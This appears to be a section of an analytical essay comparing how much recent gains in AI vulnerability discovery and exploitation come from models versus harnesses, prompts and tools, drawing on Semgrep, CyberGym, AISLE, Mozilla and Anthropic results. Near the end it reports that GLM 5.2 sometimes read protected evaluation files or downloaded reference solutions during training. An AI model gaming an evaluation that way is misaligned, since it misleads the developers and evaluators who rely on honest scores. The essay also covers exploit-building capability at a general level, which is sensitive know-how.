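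Niels Provos, a security researcher, accidentally tested an agent that couldn't run the software it was examining. In 1998 he had committed the OpenBSD code that contains the SACK bug. In an article for the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, he describes pointing an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at that code after Anthropic had announced the bug. The agent's container couldn't start OpenBSD, so the agent could only analyse the source. It identified the bug but produced no proof of concept.

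Provos then used Opus 4.6, with some manual steering, to build a fuzzer for the single function. Within seconds the fuzzer isolated the trigger, at the boundary where a 32-bit number changes sign. A test on a complete OpenBSD system then crashed the kernel. Running the code produced the exact input and confirmed a suspicion that came from reading it. But Provos had already chosen the code to examine, and that choice is much of the work of finding a bug in a kernel.

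### Different models in one harness

The reverse experiment keeps the harness and changes the model. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), every model received the same prompt, which explained the flaw and suggested a way to search for it. F1 fell from 36.4 percent with Claude Opus 4.7 to 23.6 percent with Opus 4.8, then rose to 65.6 percent with Opus 5.

Eleven days later, Semgrep gave Opus 5 an F1 of 51.0 percent on what it calls the same benchmark. The scores of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and several other models were unchanged. The lower score halves Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.7, from 29.2 points to 14.6, and Semgrep doesn't explain the change. Opus 5 is clearly better than its predecessors either way, but anyone who quotes the larger gain should also mention the smaller one.

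Scores also changed between June and August. The open model GLM 5.2 fell about 12 points, from 39 percent to 26.8 percent, with no new version of the model. Semgrep says results for this kind of flaw are noisy from run to run. Many of the gaps between models in its tables are smaller than 12 points.

If the higher score for Opus 5 is right, a model with only a prompt beat the best combination from June, GPT-5.5 in Semgrep's harness. A harness can lose its advantage when a new model can find the relevant code by itself. But in August the best recall in a specialised harness was 72.2 percent, well above either figure for Opus 5, so the harness was still useful.

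Tests without any tools come closest to measuring reasoning alone. In Heelan's test, Sonnet 3.5 had 0 finds in 100 runs, Sonnet 3.7 had 3 and o3 had 8. A larger test, described in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026), gave less favorable results. It used 435 vulnerable C functions, each paired with its patched version. A model scored on a pair only if it reported something in the vulnerable function and nothing in the patched one, which random guessing would achieve about 25 percent of the time.

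| Model and request | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, in the original study of 2024 | 12.9% |
| Opus 4.6, list the flaws | 13.6% |
| Opus 4.6, with limited evidence for each flaw | 19.3% |
| Opus 4.6, with a detailed justification for each | 20.1% |
| Opus 4.6, the same, plus a second agent as judge | 23.2% |

With the simplest prompt, two years of model progress raised the score by less than one point, while asking for a justification raised it by more than six. Taken at face value, this would mean the prompt's wording mattered far more than the model.

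The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, as Walker acknowledges. GPT-4 only had to answer yes or no, whereas Opus listed every flaw it found. Opus got no credit for a pair if it found a second, genuine flaw that the patch had not fixed, so a model that finds more flaws can score worse. Opus identified the specific known flaw in 25 to 29 percent of the pairs, depending on the request, but there is no such figure for GPT-4. The test also omits the callers and data structures needed to find many of these bugs, so it probably understates how much models have improved at reading code.

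AISLE reports another comparison within one harness, its own scanner. On a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, gpt-5.4 succeeded in all three runs, while its two smaller versions each succeeded in one of three. Two small open models succeeded in two of three. With so few runs, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

The largest measured jump between two models is in exploiting vulnerabilities rather than finding them. Anthropic gave models 50 known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked them to turn each into an attack that runs code of the attacker's choice. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 of 250 trials and Mythos in 181. Both models had the same tools, so the tools alone can't explain the difference. But this comparison corresponds to the step from 10 to 60 in the invented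 table, which includes the whole interaction between reasoning and tools. We would need to test both models without tools to tell how much of the jump comes from using tools better.

The improvement may also differ between tasks. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW tested Mythos and called it "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less powerful at validating exploits. This is some evidence that the newest models improved at reading code as well as at using tools.

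### CyberGym and OSS-Scanner

According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models went from finding under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Anthropic adds that, as a result, maintainers now receive high-quality reports instead of mostly slop.

In its main setting, CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce a known vulnerability, not whether it can find one. The agent receives the source code and a description of the bug, and has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes how the agent submits an input, learns whether the program crashed, and tries again until it declares an answer final. This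 is reproduction with execution, at level 4. The rise from 20 to 85 percent took place entirely in the right-hand column of the table.

*CyberGym* (2025) also tested an agent, OpenHands with GPT-4.1, without giving it the bug descriptions. This task is much closer to discovery, and the agent reproduced only 3.5 percent of the bugs. The same test on a 2026 model would be a better measure of discovery than the headline score.

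Some of the successes are also accidental. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examined a set of results with a pass rate of 85.3 percent and checked whether each input had triggered the intended bug. In 89 cases it had triggered something else, and in 10 the evidence was insufficient. Counting only confirmed hits lowers the pass rate to 78.8 percent, a drop far too small to explain the rise since 2025.

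The "over 85 percent" for CyberGym is easy to confuse with a result from OSS-Scanner, a service that Anthropic launched in the same post. Penetration testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version of the scanner. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). So 88 percent met the criteria and 99 percent were real. Anthropic gives no comparable rate for early 2025, so these figures can't show an improvement or its cause.

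OSS-Scanner's results show that a current model and harness can produce accurate reports without a person filtering them, since its findings go to maintainers unreviewed. The developers of wolfSSL counted only 2 false reports among 74, though just 5 received CVE numbers, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). Curl's maintainers also received reports that were mostly true but led to few listed vulnerabilities.

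OSS-Scanner's models and harness both differ from those behind the low-quality AI bug reports of early 2025. It uses models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos. According to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026), each project also supplies an isolated test environment, and reports include steps to reproduce the bug. Anthropic credits the models with the improvement when it writes "as a result", but running code and a change in who submits the reports also contributed.

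### AISLE's argument for the system

AISLE sums up its position as "system over model". Its argument starts from the observation that small models recognise some serious bugs when shown the right code. The evidence for this is strong for the FreeBSD overflow, which all eight of AISLE's models detected, but much weaker for the OpenBSD bug.

AISLE then has to get the right code in front of the model without knowing where the bug is, so it shows a cheap model every file. Scanning the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels and running all the tests on six models cost less than $100 in total. Semgrep had objected that AISLE's original test isolated the vulnerable code beforehand. The kernel scan is a fair reply because it was run without specifying which files mattered.

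The argument also depends on people being able to keep up with the scanner's findings. AISLE reviewed only the highest-ranked findings that survived the scanner's triage, using coding assistants whose underlying models it doesn't name. If those models were much stronger than the scanning model, the system still relied on a strong model, but at a later stage.

From these steps AISLE concludes that throughput can compensate for intelligence, and that many adequate searches can find things that one brilliant search misses. AISLE's own results provide the best objection. Its commercial system had found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. When AISLE tried the simple scanner on them, the models reliably detected only a handful, and some of the others went undetected by every model. The OpenSSL bug described above was the one they detected most reliably. Reading a file a thousand times won't help much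 if a model's chance of recognising the bug is close to zero.

Others have reached conclusions like AISLE's. Provos replaced the Claude models in an elaborate workflow with the open model GLM 5.1, without changing the workflow, and GLM found an eighteen-year-old flaw in a widely used library. This shows that the workflow doesn't depend on one company's models, but not that the models are equally good, because GLM worked on a different library. GLM also needed an average of 27 million tokens per run, compared with about 10 million for Opus and Sonnet. Provos concedes that the quality of the model "sets the floor", and a smaller version of the Qwen model couldn't run the workflow at all.

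The consultancy SRLabs says that a good process makes differences between models "secondary". Gemma 4, with about 3.8 billion active parameters, made three genuine findings that much larger models had missed. It did so after the consultants split the job into six small tasks and gave it explicit file paths and search commands. It returned incomplete results when given the whole job in one prompt. The consultants had chosen much of the context themselves, and three findings are a small basis for generalising.

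### The argument for stronger models

One argument for crediting the models is that the same harness finds more vulnerabilities when a better model runs in it. Mozilla says each model upgrade improved every stage of its pipeline, from spotting a possible bug to writing the test case and explaining the bug. Semgrep's scores for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 support this argument for web applications.

Those who credit the gain mainly to the models can also point to how simple some of the best harnesses are. Carlini's was a short script that started Claude Code once per file. If an elaborate system were the main cause, a script like that shouldn't have found bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. On this view, newer models now do work the harness used to do, such as choosing files and planning the search. But Claude Code is itself a substantial harness, and Carlini typically gave it a program compiled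 with AddressSanitizer, so the model had more tool support than the short script suggests.

Cloudflare considers Mythos different in kind from earlier models because it can combine several small flaws into one working attack. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated*, an online essay by a penetration tester, accepts that GPT-5.5 is comparable to Mythos in most security work, but argues that the sceptics go too far when they say the same about discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

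Semgrep's test of Mythos is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that the gain comes mainly from reasoning. Running in Claude Security, Mythos found 20 of 144 known access flaws and ranked 15th out of 17 on recall, behind models that aren't generally considered stronger overall. Reasoning ability evidently doesn't guarantee coverage. One explanation is that Claude Security searches for many kinds of flaw, while the other models were prompted to look for this one. Semgrep also used a different method to match Mythos's findings to the answer key. But if the prompt and the product's settings explain the result, they can matter more than the model.

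Some of the disagreement comes from answering different questions. AISLE mainly asks what it takes to find a given bug now, and for some bugs a cheap model in a decent system is enough. Mozilla's numbers raise the question of why so many more bugs were found in 2026. Even if a cheap system could find many of those bugs, it may not be the reason for the increase.

### Other things that changed

Newer models often have larger budgets. One run of Semgrep's benchmark cost $22.23 with Opus 5 and $3.35 with GPT-5.6 Luna, whose F1 was 48.0 percent. Combining the findings from six Luna runs would cost less than one Opus run and would probably raise recall but add false positives. Opus's advantage in a single-run comparison might therefore disappear at equal spending. Mozilla hasn't published how much computing time it used to find the 22 bugs or the 271.

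Training data can make a new model look better at reasoning than it is. Old bugs have public patches, descriptions and often inputs that trigger them, and a model trained later will have seen more of these. *CyberGym* checked for this with GPT-4.1. On 142 bugs disclosed after the model's training data ended, it succeeded 5 times without a description, or 3.5 percent, the same rate as on the whole benchmark. This is only weak evidence that memorisation didn't raise its score, because with five successes the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent. The result also can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026, whose training data may include the benchmark itself. New bugs, such as those in Firefox, avoid the problem of memorised answers, but the model may still be familiar with the software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* warns that models do best on software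 like that in their training data, which includes the major browsers and the Linux kernel, and may do worse on medical devices or industrial controls.

Tools can also let an agent look up the answer. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) records whether each agent on CyberGym had network access, and keeps its own agent offline to stop it from searching for the disclosed bugs. The makers of GLM 5.2 reported that during training the model sometimes read protected evaluation files or downloaded reference solutions. When an agent scores higher with tools, part of the gain may come from looking up answers.

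Developers also train models to use tools, which makes the rows and columns of the four-cell table harder to separate. If a company trains a model to debug by running programs, the gain is attributed to the model but appears only when the tools are present. Testing the model without tools may then put it in a situation it wasn't trained for. GLM-5.3 may be an example. Its maker reports large gains over GLM-5.2 in exploitation and a leading score on CyberGym, where agents can test their inputs. On Semgrep's search for missing permission checks, it did slightly worse than GLM-5.2. Noise could explain the drop, and the tests cover different kinds of flaw, but one would expect this pattern if the new training had mostly improved the use of feedback.

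Human expertise is another uncontrolled factor. Axios reports that companies testing Mythos-like models consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and its engineers adjusted the harness as the bugs came in. Some of the apparent progress in models or tools must come from people learning how to use both.

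Nearly everyone who has measured these effects has a commercial interest in the result. Semgrep and AISLE sell systems built around models and conclude that the system matters more than the model. ZeroPath, which published Walker's test, also sells such a system, and Walker recommends embedding the model in a larger system. Anthropic sells models and emphasises their progress. Semgrep discloses its interest and kept its own harness out of the August rankings for that reason. Results that run against a company's interest deserve extra weight, such as AISLE's admission that its cheap scanner would miss most of the OpenSSL bugs, and the high score Semgrep gave Opus 5 with only a prompt.
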